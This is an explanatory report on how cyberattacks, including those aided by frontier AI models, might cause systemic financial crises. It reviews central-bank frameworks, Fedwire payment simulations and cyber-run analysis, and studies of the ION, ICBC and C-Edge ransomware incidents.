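# AI-enabled cyberattacks and systemic financial crises: the evidence and the macroprudential tools

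## How a cyberattack could become a financial crisis

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to steal, alter or block data or the computer systems that hold it. Banks and the networks that connect them face these attacks constantly, and some succeed. But Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues (2025) knew of no cyberattack that had caused a crisis across the financial system when they reviewed the subject for the European Central Bank in *Cyber resilience stress testing from a macroprudential perspective*.

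The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the stability of the whole financial system, set up a group in 2017 to study whether a cyberattack could cause a financial crisis, and published its findings in 2020. The question became more pressing in 2026, when AI companies announced models that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The ESRB issued a warning about these models on 7 July 2026. In *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*, the ESRB's first vice-chair, Rehn (2026), called this a new phase in thinking about financial stability.

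### What banks do for one another in a day

When an employer pays a worker who uses a different bank, the employer's bank lowers the employer's balance and sends an instruction to the worker's bank, which raises the worker's balance. The employer's bank now owes the worker's bank money. It settles this debt by transferring funds from its account at the central bank to the other bank's account there. In Britain, the Bank of England runs the system for these transfers, Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS), which settles over £700 billion on an average day, according to Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024) in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*.

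Trades in shares, bonds and derivatives must be cleared and settled. Clearing means working out what each party owes, and settlement is the final transfer of the money and securities. For many trades, a clearing house (also called a central counterparty) becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither side has to worry that the other will fail. To protect itself, the clearing house collects deposits, known as margin, from its members and can demand more when prices move. A member that misses such a demand may face default procedures, even if its balance sheet is healthy. Payment systems, clearing houses and the depositories that record who owns which securities are together called financial market infrastructures (FMIs).

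A bank uses the payments it receives during the day to fund the payments it sends, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) explains, so it operates with less idle cash than an outsider might guess. If one large bank stops sending payments, the others still owe the same amounts but have not received some of the money they were counting on. They can borrow from each other, or from the central bank by pledging securities as collateral, but pledging securities also requires working computers.

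The end of the business day matters because wages, margin and loans between banks fall due on a particular day, called the value date. A payment that arrives at four in the afternoon instead of ten in the morning usually does little harm, but one that arrives the next morning may leave a household without its wages or a bank short of cash overnight. Technicians also face a deadline, because many banks update account balances in overnight runs. If a run fails, the bank opens the next day with out-of-date balances and a backlog.

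The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the UK financial system, expects the system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the value date, even in severe but plausible disruptions. This was tested on 14 August 2023, when a technical problem stopped RTGS settlement for six hours, and on 18 July 2024, when a failure at Swift, the messaging network that banks use to send payment instructions, stopped high-value sterling payments for four hours. Adeney and colleagues report that on both days every payment had settled by the close. The committee accepts that rushing to meet the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it.

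### Systemic, systematic or merely expensive

A systemic event is a disruption that spreads beyond the institutions it first hits and stops the financial system from providing services the economy depends on. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) uses a test from EU law, under which a disruption in the financial system must threaten "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy" to be systemic.

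Large losses alone do not turn a cyberattack into a financial crisis. In 2018 criminals planted software at Cosmos Bank in India that approved false requests from cash machines, and within two hours their accomplices withdrew $11 million in 28 countries. Fraudulent transfers brought the total to about $13.5 million, but the damage did not spread beyond Cosmos. An IT failure at RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank in 2012 came closer to causing a crisis, because it affected at least 6.5 million customers and hampered the banks' participation in settlement. Even so, the Bank of England wrote in 2024 that no operational incident in the UK financial sector had yet resulted in financial instability.

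In its July 2026 note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, the ESRB calls cyber risk "systematic" when attackers strike many institutions independently of one another, and "systemic" when attacks harm the institutions collectively and impair the financial system's functions. (Investors use "systematic risk" differently, to mean risk that diversification cannot remove.) If twenty small banks each lose online banking in a different week, the risk is systematic, and each bank may well cope. If all twenty lose the ability to make payments on the same afternoon and their customers' suppliers go unpaid, the risk may be systemic. The difference is a matter of degree, and enough independent incidents could become systemic by eroding public trust.

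*The making of a cyber crash* (Ros, 2020), the longer study behind the ESRB's 2020 report, describes that border with two thresholds. The lower one marks the level of disruption within which authorities want the system to operate. The upper one marks the point at which the damage to the economy becomes too great to bear. The gap between them represents the system's capacity to absorb shocks. The thresholds are hard to apply, because Ros acknowledges that measuring an incident's impact still rests mainly on judgement, and that adding up the damage at each firm does not correctly measure the damage to the system.

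### Three channels

The ESRB distinguishes three channels by which a failure at one institution reaches others, and later central-bank work has kept them.

Through the operational channel, a failure at one firm can stop others from working. When hardware failed at the card network Visa in June 2018, 5.2 million transactions did not go through properly, so even a shopkeeper with a working till could lose a sale. Financial firms can also spread disruption by defending themselves. A bank that suspects an intruder at a partner may sensibly cut the connection, but doing so can disrupt others that rely on it.

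Through the financial channel, other firms lose money or run short of cash. For example, a builder might expect a client's payment at noon and have to pay a supplier at four. If the client's bank is down, the builder must borrow, even though the client is solvent and the builder's own bank is working. Banks depend on one another's payments in the same way, but for far larger sums, and simulations of a failed bank have estimated the shortfall.

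In the confidence channel, an attack on one bank can make people doubt others. A saver who hears that another bank has lost its records may worry that hers could too, and move her money out. Investors may react similarly by selling assets or refusing to renew loans.

The channels reinforce one another, as the ESRB illustrated with a hypothetical case. Bank X, a large domestic bank, installs a supplier's update to the software that processes payments overnight. The update corrupts the payment data. Staff try to enter the overnight jobs by hand, miss the cut-off for the next day's balances, and fall further behind. Cards, cash machines and mobile banking stop working, and other banks cannot settle payments with Bank X. Small firms lose revenue. Eventually, customers begin to doubt that their balances are correct. False reports on social media blame hackers, and neither the bank nor the authorities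 can rebut them because they do not yet know the cause. Customers of other banks start withdrawing deposits. Foreign lenders cannot distinguish between the country's banks, so they charge them all more.

The ESRB's second case, unlike the first, involves a deliberate attack. Intruders spend months inside Bank Y's systems, tamper with its backups and recovery procedures, and then wipe account balances and alter the payment software. The central bank could lend to Bank Y, but emergency lending is meant for solvent banks with temporary problems, and Bank Y has lost the records that would help show that it is solvent and that its problem is temporary.

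In the ESRB's analysis, a cyberattack becomes a financial crisis when banks go from being unable to lend to one another to being unwilling. Banks that cannot reach each other's systems can process payments by hand or agree to settle later, as long as each trusts the other to pay. Once they expect large losses and do not know where the losses will fall, these workarounds fail, and the later stages look like those of an ordinary banking crisis.

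The ESRB's working group wrote the scenarios to find a route to a crisis, so they don't show how likely one is. In a third case, attackers scramble prices and positions at a clearing house. The ESRB judged that the resulting turmoil might shut markets for days but was unlikely to resemble a financial crisis. Ros concluded that operational contagion alone can affect the whole system without endangering its stability, and that a systemic event also requires the financial or the confidence channel. Vermeulen and colleagues, who could also draw on a later simulation of the Dutch banking sector, likewise found that contagion could produce a systemic event only under rather extreme conditions.

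The Bank of England regards loss of confidence as the most likely route to instability, because firms can often find other funding or switch to manual processes but cannot easily restore trust. That seems right, and it suggests that how long the uncertainty lasts may matter more than whether an accident or an attack caused it. Ros argues that deliberate attacks are more dangerous than accidents, partly because people understand the causes of an accident sooner. But Bank X's accident ends in panic because its engineers take too long to find the fault. Motive still matters, since thieves want the payment system to keep running, whereas an attacker who wants to destroy records has reason to prolong the uncertainty.

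### A policy built for credit and cash

Supervisors have long checked whether each bank is sound, while macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole financial system stable. Ros adopts the International Monetary Fund's definition, under which authorities use mainly prudential tools to limit systemic risk. They do this by making the system more resilient to shocks that hit it as a whole, containing weaknesses that build up over time and controlling weaknesses in its structure. A typical tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, which requires banks to fund themselves with more of their owners' money in good times so that they can bear losses in bad times.

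The emphasis on credit and cash comes from the global financial crisis. Oakes (2025), a member of the Financial Policy Committee, told an industry conference that the UK set up the committee after the crisis, so much of its early work concerned banks' financial resilience and unsustainable credit growth. Capital absorbs losses on loans, while liquid assets, which a bank can sell or pledge quickly, meet withdrawals. Both are measured in money, and regulators have standard ways of estimating how much a bank needs. Oakes noted that operational risk has no comparable common measure.

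Capital and liquidity buffers cannot restore a wiped ledger. A bank may own plenty of liquid assets and be unable to use them because the system that transfers them is down. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised this problem in 2020 and suggested that preparedness is the cyber equivalent of a capital buffer. The older tools are still useful if an operational failure turns into a run, because the problem is then a shortage of cash, which central banks know how to relieve.

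### Four questions for any incident

Cyber incidents vary too much to rank by cost or media coverage. Four questions, based on the channels and thresholds above, apply equally well to a ransomware attack, a faulty update and an official scenario.

1. How many institutions lost a service at once? The ESRB observes that stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. AI bears on this question most directly. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note, see the main danger in scale: attackers could find flaws in widely used software faster and exploit them at many firms simultaneously.

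2. For how long, measured against the settlement deadline? Six hours from early morning and six hours from mid-afternoon are different events, even if the fault is identical.

3. Did a substitute exist? It has to be one that firms can switch to easily and in time. Adeney and colleagues add a catch, which is that several firms may be counting on the same fallback, and it may not have room for them all.

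4. Did losses or withdrawals reach institutions that the incident had not touched? A yes here means that the financial or the confidence channel has opened.

The RTGS failure of August 2023 interrupted settlement for the whole of the UK's high-value payment system, but settlement resumed at lunchtime and the backlog was gone by mid-afternoon. In the Bank Y case, only one bank loses its systems at the start, but its backups are useless and rebuilding could take weeks. By the end, several of its counterparties are short of cash too.

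## When one large bank cannot send payments

In the hypothetical case of Bank Y, an attack that disabled one bank left several others short of cash. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, estimated how large such a shortage might be in the United States. They called their study a pre-mortem because it examined the effects of a crippling attack without waiting for one to happen. They took the record of real payments, deleted those sent by one bank, and recalculated how much cash every other bank would have had left at the end of the day.

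The payment data came from Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks. A Fedwire payment moves reserves, the balances banks hold at the Federal Reserve, from one bank's account to another's. The data are from 2018, when Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day. The five most active banks sent nearly half of that, while the median bank sent less than $1 million.

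### A bank that can receive but not send

The paper assumes that the attacked bank receives payments as usual for a full day but sends none. The bank can still receive them because a payment takes effect when Fedwire gets the sender's instruction, so the money reaches the recipient's account even if the recipient's own computers are down. The paper calls such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

In a simple example, banks A, B and C each hold 10 in cash. A owes B 30, B owes C 30, and C owes A 30, so they must settle 90 of debt with 30 of cash. On a normal day they do this in instalments. A pays B 10, B pays C 20, C pays A 30, A pays B the remaining 20, and B pays C the last 10. All the debts are then settled and each bank again holds 10.

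Now suppose that A can only receive.

| | A holds | B holds | C holds | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 of 90 |
| B pays C 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 of 90 |
| C pays A 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 of 90 |

Payments now stop because B still owes 20 and C still owes 10, but A holds all the cash in the system. Nobody has suffered a loss yet. If A recovers before the close and sends its 30, B and C can finish paying immediately.

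Real banks can also borrow, and most hold more cash relative to what they owe than in the example. But the example is fairly close for the largest banks. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) updated the analysis with 2020 data in *When It Rains, It Pours* and found that the five most active banks sent about four dollars a day for each dollar of reserves early that year. The ratio rose to almost six in the market turmoil of March 2020.

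### How far the shortage spreads

Payment records do not show how much cash a bank thinks it needs, so the study infers this from the bank's past balances. It takes the bank's average end-of-day reserves over the previous 30 days and subtracts two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the balance typically varies around its average). A bank counts as impaired if the missing payments would push its balance below that line. For a bank that averages $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, the line is $8 billion. An impaired bank is therefore unusually short of cash, but it may still be able to pay its debts.

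If one of the five most active banks had been unable to send payments on an average day in 2018, an estimated 6 percent of institutions would have become impaired. They would have included many of the biggest banks, because large banks send much of their money to one another, and held about 38 percent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The version of Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* gives an average of 31 percent of the network. These estimates depend on modelling choices, such as the threshold for impairment, so "roughly a third" is a safer reading than either figure.

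If the attack permanently destroyed the bank's records and other banks had to write off the payments they never received, a bank at the 95th percentile of those impaired could lose an amount equal to 37 percent of its core capital. That would put its solvency in doubt, in addition to leaving it short of cash, but it would take a much worse attack than the one-day outage in the main scenario.

An attacker can also increase the damage by choosing the day. Payments bunch around certain dates, and an attack on one of those dates would do about 11 percent more damage than average. An intruder who had studied the target's payments could pick a day that raised the impact by about 25 percent. With full knowledge of the whole network, which the researchers consider unlikely, the increase would be 63 percent.

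Lengthening an outage adds more damage than timing the attack well. In a simulated five-day outage, with other banks paying normally and no authority stepping in, the cash needed to bring impaired banks back up to their thresholds grew from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth. The Federal Reserve would have had to expand its balance sheet by roughly a fifth to supply this cash. For March 2020, the same calculation gives $164 billion on the first day and almost $1.5 trillion by the fifth.

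Market stress makes the system more fragile because trading creates more payments, and more of them pass through the largest banks. At the worst point in early March 2020, an attack on a top-five bank would have impaired banks responsible for around 60 percent of payments, compared with about 40 percent on average over the year. The Federal Reserve then lent heavily and bought assets to calm the markets. This also gave banks more reserves, which made them better able to withstand missing payments, and the share fell steeply.

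### When other banks stop paying too

So far the example has assumed that the other banks keep paying as normal. Suppose instead that B notices that A's 30 has not arrived and keeps its own 10. C still sends A the 10 it holds, so only 10 of the 90 moves, compared with 30 before. B has protected itself, since it ends the day with 10 instead of nothing, but C does not receive the money it was counting on.

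After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some US banks could not send payments and accumulated cash they did not want, according to *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019). Other banks did not know what they would receive later in the day, so they held on to their cash, which economists call liquidity hoarding.

In their pre-mortem, Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once the gap between what it has sent and what it has received exceeds its largest gap at any minute of 2018. This hoarding barely changed the share of impaired banks, presumably because it helps the bank that hoards but hurts the banks it would have paid. It did increase the value of failed payments, because the other banks withheld an average of about three-quarters of a day's US GDP on top of what the attacked bank failed to send. Together, the unsent payments could exceed 2.5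 times daily GDP.

The value of unsent payments does not measure lost output. Fedwire normally carries between twenty and thirty times daily GDP, according to the paper's figures, so the unsent payments amount to about a tenth of a normal day's traffic. Most of those lost to hoarding were transfers between banks, not payments on behalf of customers. A few large transfers may be easier to send by a backup method than thousands of small ones, though the authors note that much ordinary business may depend indirectly on these interbank transfers.

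Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that forgone payments in their hoarding scenario would have been nearly three times as large in March 2020 as in the rest of the year. The scenario may understate hoarding in a real attack because it assumes that banks react only to missing payments. A bank that read about the attack in the news might stop paying even though its own receipts were normal.

### Small banks and shared suppliers

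Large banks spend heavily on security, so an attacker might prefer smaller targets. One study examined this risk with a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome and searches for the smallest event that would cause it. The study looked for the fewest small banks that would impair one of the top five banks if they stopped sending payments.

Among US banks with less than $10 billion in assets, such a group existed on 23 of the 250 business days in 2018. It contained 24 banks on average, although five or fewer were enough on half of those days. Among banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, such a group existed on 101 days and contained ten banks on average. An attacker would find it much harder to pick such a group, because the study identified them with hindsight, and on some of these days a large bank was already close to its own threshold.

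Adding the US branches of foreign banks, which hold few assets but send a lot of payments, changed the result sharply. When the branches were added to the banks under $10 billion, a suitable group existed on 180 days. When they were added to the mid-sized banks, one existed every day, and a single institution was usually enough. Supervisors who set rules by asset size can therefore miss firms that matter a great deal to payments.

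An attack on a shared supplier could disrupt several banks at once. The authors modelled the failure of a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, using regulators' records to identify its clients. If none of those clients could send payments, banks holding an average of 60 percent of assets would become impaired. That figure appears to include the clients themselves, whereas the 38 percent for an attack on a single bank excludes that bank, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

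Banks also share a dependency on payment systems that offset debts against each other. In the example, each bank owes 30 and expects 30, so netting the debts would settle all 90 without any cash. CHIPS, a private US payment system, does this for large dollar payments, and CLS does it for currency trades. If CHIPS failed and banks sent the same payments through Fedwire, the extra payments would total about three times the banks' reserves. For CLS, they would total about twice the reserves.

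### A real attack on a supplier

The pre-mortem is a calculation, but *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies a real attack that followed a similar path. Attackers broke into a technology company that more than 50 US financial institutions used to send their Fedwire payments. When the company discovered the intrusion, it took its systems offline to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual connection for several days. The paper does not name the company or give the dates, to protect confidentiality.

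The study compared the supplier's customers with institutions that did not use it. For each pair of banks, it measured the change in payments from the same weekday a week earlier, then calculated how much further payments fell when the sender was a customer. This cancels out anything that affected all banks alike, such as a quiet day in the markets. On the first day, customers sent 33 percent fewer payments than the comparison implied, and 46 percent less by value. On the last day, they still sent 18 percent less by value.

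The system as a whole kept working. The supplier's customers normally sent about 0.7 percent of the value on Fedwire, so losing 46 percent of that disrupted only 0.32 percent of the total. The biggest US banks were not customers. The five most active banks each send about a tenth of Fedwire's value on average, roughly fourteen times as much as all of the supplier's customers together.

The customers also had other ways to pay. They could enter payments on a website or telephone the Federal Reserve, which usually accepted no more than three transactions per call. Staff needed advance authorisation and had to prove their identity, and many struggled. Only 74 percent of the customers sent any payment on the first day, compared with 93 percent normally. Those that could send payments favoured large ones later in the day, which kept more money moving. The Federal Reserve agreed to keep Fedwire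 open late, and on the first day the customers sent 13 percent of the value of their payments after the usual close. If no customer had switched to another method, the disruption would have been more than twice as large.

The supplier's customers still accumulated cash, as the pre-mortem predicts, because they kept receiving money that they could not send on. Their reserves rose by 16 percent relative to those of other banks. Banks that had never used the supplier received less than they expected. The more a bank normally relied on payments from the customers, the more its receipts from them fell on the first day.

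These bystanders found the money elsewhere. The largest drew down their reserves. Other large banks borrowed in the overnight loan market, as Kotidis and Schreft (2022) describe in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, an earlier version of the study. Smaller ones borrowed from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks against collateral. The bystanders also used the extra evening hours to send payments they had delayed. Their own payments fell, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and the shortage did not spread further. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, adds that large banks coped better than small ones.

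More than 50 institutions lost a service at once, the outage lasted for days, and the shortage reached banks that the supplier had never served. The incident stayed small because the customers had a slow substitute and the banks that ran short could still borrow. The substitute would have helped much less if one of the largest banks had lost its connection, because a bank that sends a tenth of the country's large payments cannot phone them in three at a time.

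### Would depositors run?

A run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money, could drain far more cash than missing payments do. Duffie and Younger asked whether the largest US banks could survive one that began with a cyberattack. They looked at wholesale deposits, the large balances that companies, investment funds and other institutions keep at banks. These customers need their money every day and can move it quickly.

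The twelve large institutions in their sample had about $2.8 trillion of these deposits in late 2018. Regulators require such banks to hold enough cash and easily sold securities, known as high-quality liquid assets, to last through 30 days of stress. Duffie and Younger suspected that a cyber run would be larger and faster than the rules assume, so they added two harsher versions of those assumptions. The figures in the table are percentages of wholesale deposits.

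| | First day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals under the regulators' assumptions | 10 | 24 |
| Withdrawals in an "adverse" cyber run | 20 | 50 |
| Withdrawals in a "severe" cyber run | 30 | 75 |
| Funds available, twelve banks together | 25 (reserves) | 78 (all liquid assets) |
| Funds available, custody banks | 17 (reserves) | about 50 (all liquid assets) |

Together, the twelve banks could meet the adverse run. In the severe run, depositors would take 30 percent on the first day and the banks would have 25 percent in reserves, a gap of about $140 billion. Banks could sell government bonds, but the cash would arrive the next day. They could instead borrow against the bonds on the same day, and the Federal Reserve could also lend. It lent the Bank of New York $23 billion in 1985, when a software failure left the bank unable to deliver securities it owed. Duffie and Younger conclude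 that the banks have enough cash to survive even a relatively extreme run.

That conclusion is weaker for custody banks, which hold securities on behalf of investors. On these figures, withdrawals in the adverse run would exceed their reserves on the first day and use up all their liquid assets by the thirtieth. Duffie and Younger also concede that their withdrawal speeds are guesses. A bank can't be sure of borrowing against its bonds either, because lenders who feared that an attack might freeze their cash could refuse to lend however good the collateral was. Duffie and Younger do not expect this even in a severe run, but they think it plausible in an extreme one.

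It is less clear whether depositors would run. If an attack stops a bank from paying anyone, customers gain nothing by being first in the queue. Eisenbach and colleagues note this, but add that customers might still pull money out of parts of the bank that were working, or out of other banks for fear that those were next. Duffie and Younger think loyalty would do little to stop them, since a company can move its cash to be sure of making payroll without doubting its bank's creditworthiness.

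Much of the money might go to funds that invest in government debt. These funds have no direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment system and could not easily handle thousands of companies' daily payments. Payments might therefore slow down badly even if every bank had enough cash to survive.

The International Monetary Fund examined deposits after past cyberattacks and found no significant cyber runs, only modest and somewhat persistent outflows at smaller US banks. The finding appears in *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*, the newspaper Blueprint's reprint of the Fund's 2024 article. Attacks on small banks may be a poor guide to an attack on a very large one, though, and depositors have little reason to leave a bank that recovers within a day or two.

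The US bank runs of March 2023, which had nothing to do with hacking, show how quickly large depositors can move. According to a summary of the payments data, *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, on Sascha Steffen's website, 22 banks had significant outflows on 10 or 13 March, and two of them failed. Large institutional depositors led the withdrawals, which lasted only a few days, and most of the money went to bigger banks that seemed safer. This supports Duffie and Younger's assumption that a run would be heaviest at the start. But if hackers struck one of the biggest banks, depositors might doubt the others too.

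In *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness*, Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues (2026) found that shares in banks that hackers had attacked before 2023 did better than those of other banks during the 2023 banking turmoil. They suggest that supervisors had been stricter with the attacked banks, which left them less exposed to the problems behind the crisis. The result covers share prices rather than deposits, and it concerns the years after an attack, when a bank has had time to repair the damage.

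### If several large banks failed together

None of these studies can show what would happen if several large banks lost their systems at once, which is the possibility that makes AI worrying for financial stability. The example suggests why this would be harder to manage. When only A cannot send payments, a central-bank loan of 20 to B lets B finish paying C, and C can then finish paying A, so 60 of the 90 settles. If C cannot send payments either, the same loan lets B finish paying C, but C cannot pay A, so only 30 settles.

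During the real attack, the biggest banks kept working and the banks that ran short could still borrow, so the attack doesn't show what would happen if several of the biggest banks stopped working. More banks would then need loans, and fewer lenders would be able to send them.

Duffie and Younger's arithmetic works for one bank at a time, because they assume that the bank can sell $100 billion of government bonds a day without moving the price. If all twelve banks tried that at once, they would be selling $1.2 trillion a day into a market that traded several hundred billion. They could borrow against the bonds instead, but they would all need lenders at the same time.

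The pre-mortem's estimates leave out the combination of many banks unable to send payments, frightened counterparties and a slow recovery. Its supplier scenario comes closest, since it stops several banks from sending payments at once, but the outage lasts one day and every other bank keeps paying as usual. The pre-mortem models hoarding and five-day outages only for an attack on a single bank.

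## Ransomware attacks on ION, ICBC and C-Edge

The attack on the unnamed Fedwire supplier is the best-measured case of a cyberattack that disrupted firms beyond its victim. Three better-known ransomware attacks also disrupted other firms elsewhere in the financial system. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them. The victims were ION, which supplies software for derivatives trading; ICBC Financial Services, a dealer in US government bonds; and C-Edge, which runs systems for small Indian banks.

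### ION, January 2023

Banks and brokers use software from ION Cleared Derivatives to place and process trades that go through a clearing house. On 31 January 2023 ION shut off access to some of its services after hackers seized control of its servers, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. The outage affected 42 clients, and some of them had to process trades by hand. Insurance Journal (2023) linked the attack to LockBit, a Russian ransomware gang.

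An executive at CME Group, which runs a large US clearing house, told a public hearing that the outage had hit about 20 percent of its clearing members, the firms that deal directly with the clearing house for themselves and their customers. CME had 67 clearing members, so about 13 were affected. To collect the right margin, a clearing member must know what each customer holds, and without its usual software it must work this out by hand. According to a press report that Kotidis and Schreft cite, the broker StoneX could not check payment and transfer requests, which delayed its clearing and execution services.

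The outage also delayed official data. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), publishes the weekly Commitments of Traders report on the positions that different groups of investors hold in futures markets. On 2 February the CFTC (2023) announced that some clearing members could not supply timely and accurate data. It delayed the report until it had data on every trade (Insurance Journal, *U.S. CFTC Traders Report Delayed by Ransomware Attack on Data Firm ION*, 2023). On 10 February several firms still had technical problems, according to the notices collected in CSI's *CFTC Commitments of Traders Delays* (2023), and on 16 February the CFTC postponed the report again. It was still catching up in early March.

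So traders and the public went for weeks without their usual data on who held which positions. The CFTC also noticed that the attack had apparently distorted one total, the number of contracts outstanding on a US property index. The error was trivial, but wrong figures can do more harm than missing ones because people may act on them.

### ICBC Financial Services, November 2023

ICBC Financial Services is the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank. It settles trades in US Treasury securities for other firms and arranges repurchase agreements (repos). In a repo, a borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back shortly afterwards, often the next day, so the deal works like a loan secured by the bond.

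Ransomware struck the firm on Wednesday 8 November 2023. Its email failed and staff switched to Google's, according to *Inside Wall Street's scramble after ICBC hack* (2023), a Reuters report reprinted in The Star. The firm soon owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank through which it settled its trades. That was almost 19 times its net capital, the resources it had ready to meet claims, which stood at $480.7 million.

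The debt probably arose from ordinary settlement. A settlement bank commonly pays for securities as they arrive for a dealer, and the dealer repays it later that day by selling the securities or borrowing against them. A dealer whose computers are down may still receive securities but cannot arrange the sales and loans, so it remains in debt to the settlement bank. By contrast, customers of the Fedwire supplier accumulated cash they could not send.

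ICBC's parent bank in China put money into its US unit to help repay BNY, as Bansal, Nguyen and Barbuscia (2023) reported for Reuters. A Financial Times article republished by the NZ Herald put the injection at the full $9 billion, so the parent's exact share of the repayment is uncertain.

Meanwhile the two firms settled trades by hand. ICBC's unit had a messenger carry settlement data on a USB drive, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2023). On Thursday BNY asked the Federal Reserve several times to keep Fedwire open late. The repo market usually closed at 3 p.m. but stayed open about two hours longer, according to Metals Mine (2023). ICBC's unit used the extra time to clear Wednesday's Treasury trades and Thursday's repos. It asked its clients, which it described as four independent brokers and half a dozen algorithmic traders, to stop sending it business and clear their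 trades elsewhere.

The clearest measured effect was a rise in repo "fails", in which one side does not deliver the bonds on time. Fails in Treasury securities rose from $25.5 billion to $62.2 billion in a day, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Finadium. This was the highest level since March 2023, when fails reached a comparable level without an attack on a dealer and the market coped.

The effect on prices is harder to judge. Demand was weak at the US Treasury's auction of 30-year bonds on the Thursday. Primary dealers, the large firms that buy what other bidders leave, took 24.7 percent, about twice their average for the year. In The DESK's *Impact of ICBC hack on trading US Treasuries*, a trader wondered whether the attack had scared off other bidders. A Nomura strategist thought the attack would have contributed to the rise in yields that followed. But yields had been rising steeply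 for months, and commercial banks had been buying fewer Treasuries, so the auction might have gone badly without the attack.

A week after the ICBC attack, Liang (2023), in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Domestic Finance Nellie Liang*, told a Treasury market conference that it had neither spread to other firms nor had a notable effect on the market. The claim that it had not spread is a little generous, because BNY had involuntarily lent $9 billion. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research goes further in *How Resilient is the U.S. Repo Market to Cyber-Induced Outages?* (2026), which mentions no known operational disruption of the repo market to date. That is hard to reconcile with failed deliveries more than doubling overnight, unless it refers only to disruptions of the whole market.

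### C-Edge, July 2024

C-Edge Technologies, a joint venture between the State Bank of India and Tata Consultancy Services, provides technology to cooperative and regional rural banks, which mostly serve customers outside big cities. KPMG (2024) reported that the attack mainly hit Brontoo Technology Solutions, a company that worked closely with C-Edge.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the country's main retail payment systems, including UPI, which people use to pay by phone. On 31 July 2024 it announced that it had temporarily cut C-Edge off from those systems to protect the wider payment network (NPCI, *Interruption in retail payments*, 2024). Customers of banks that relied on C-Edge could not use NPCI's systems during that time. Nearly 300 of India's roughly 1,500 cooperative and regional rural banks went offline, according to Reuters' *Small Indian banks back online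 after ransomware attack, payments authority says*.

NPCI reconnected C-Edge the next day, after C-Edge had isolated the infected machines and an independent forensic auditor had scanned the rest of its infrastructure to check that it was clean (NPCI, 2024). NPCI said the attack affected only systems in C-Edge's data centre and none of the banks' own infrastructure.

However, customers were without service for more than a day. Some had been unable to transfer money or use cash machines since Monday, according to PTI's *NPCI re-establishes connectivity with C-Edge after ransomware attack* (2024). KPMG dates NPCI's first warning of the attack to 26 July, five days before the public notice. If so, NPCI may have disconnected C-Edge more slowly than the notice suggests, although exactly when it did so is unclear.

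The four questions give quite different answers for the three attacks.

| | ION | ICBC Financial Services | C-Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions that lost a service at once | 42 clients | One dealer and about ten clients | Nearly 300 small banks |
| Duration against the settlement deadline | Data delays of more than a month | Trades settled with late opening hours; the firm's records lagged for almost four months | About three days for some customers, well past a same-day deadline |
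| Substitute | Manual processing | Manual processing and other clearing firms | None for NPCI's systems until reconnection |
| Losses or withdrawals elsewhere | No known losses | A $9 billion debt to BNY; more failed deliveries | No known losses |

### Why the damage stayed small

The C-Edge attack cut off a fifth of India's small cooperative and rural banks, but KPMG put the affected share of the country's payment volumes at only 0.5 to 1 percent. That small share explains much of the outcome. Similarly, ICBC's unit was a mid-sized firm, and the biggest Treasury traders did not clear through it.

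An outage at a larger firm could do much more damage. OFR summarises simulations by Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik, who combined data on repo transactions with ratings of firms' cybersecurity. They found that a full-day outage at certain institutions could affect over $100 billion of funding and raise repo rates by more than half a percentage point. Outages at asset managers, which supply much of the cash, did the most harm. Outages that began at peak settlement hours had the widest immediate effect, but those that began earlier in the day could be worse for firms that recover slowly.

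This explanation doesn't fit ION, because a fifth of CME's clearing members is a large share. But ION's software helped firms handle their trades, while the exchanges and clearing houses ran on their own systems. A clearing house also keeps its own record of each member's position, so members could check their manual work against it. An attack that altered the clearing house's record would have been much harder to work around.

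Manual processing works as long as the volume is manageable. BNY could enter trades by hand for one dealer with around ten clients. The Fedwire supplier's customers ran into the same limit on volume. None of them appear to have relied on a second supplier, which Kotidis and Schreft note was not among the banks' fallbacks.

A wealthy parent mattered most for ICBC's unit. Its net capital and $450 million in credit lines from affiliated companies came to about a tenth of what it owed BNY, though it could also borrow overnight from an affiliate. Darrell Duffie, who co-wrote the study of cyber runs, told Reuters that another firm in the same position might have defaulted, and that a default on trades outside a clearing house could set off others. BNY presumably held securities against the debt, so a default would have cost it far less than $9 billion, but it might still have had to sell those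 securities in an unsettled market.

Duffie argued that the ICBC attack strengthened the case for putting more Treasury trades through a clearing house. Doing so would contain a similar failure, but it would also make the market more dependent on the clearing house's computers.

### Disconnecting the victim

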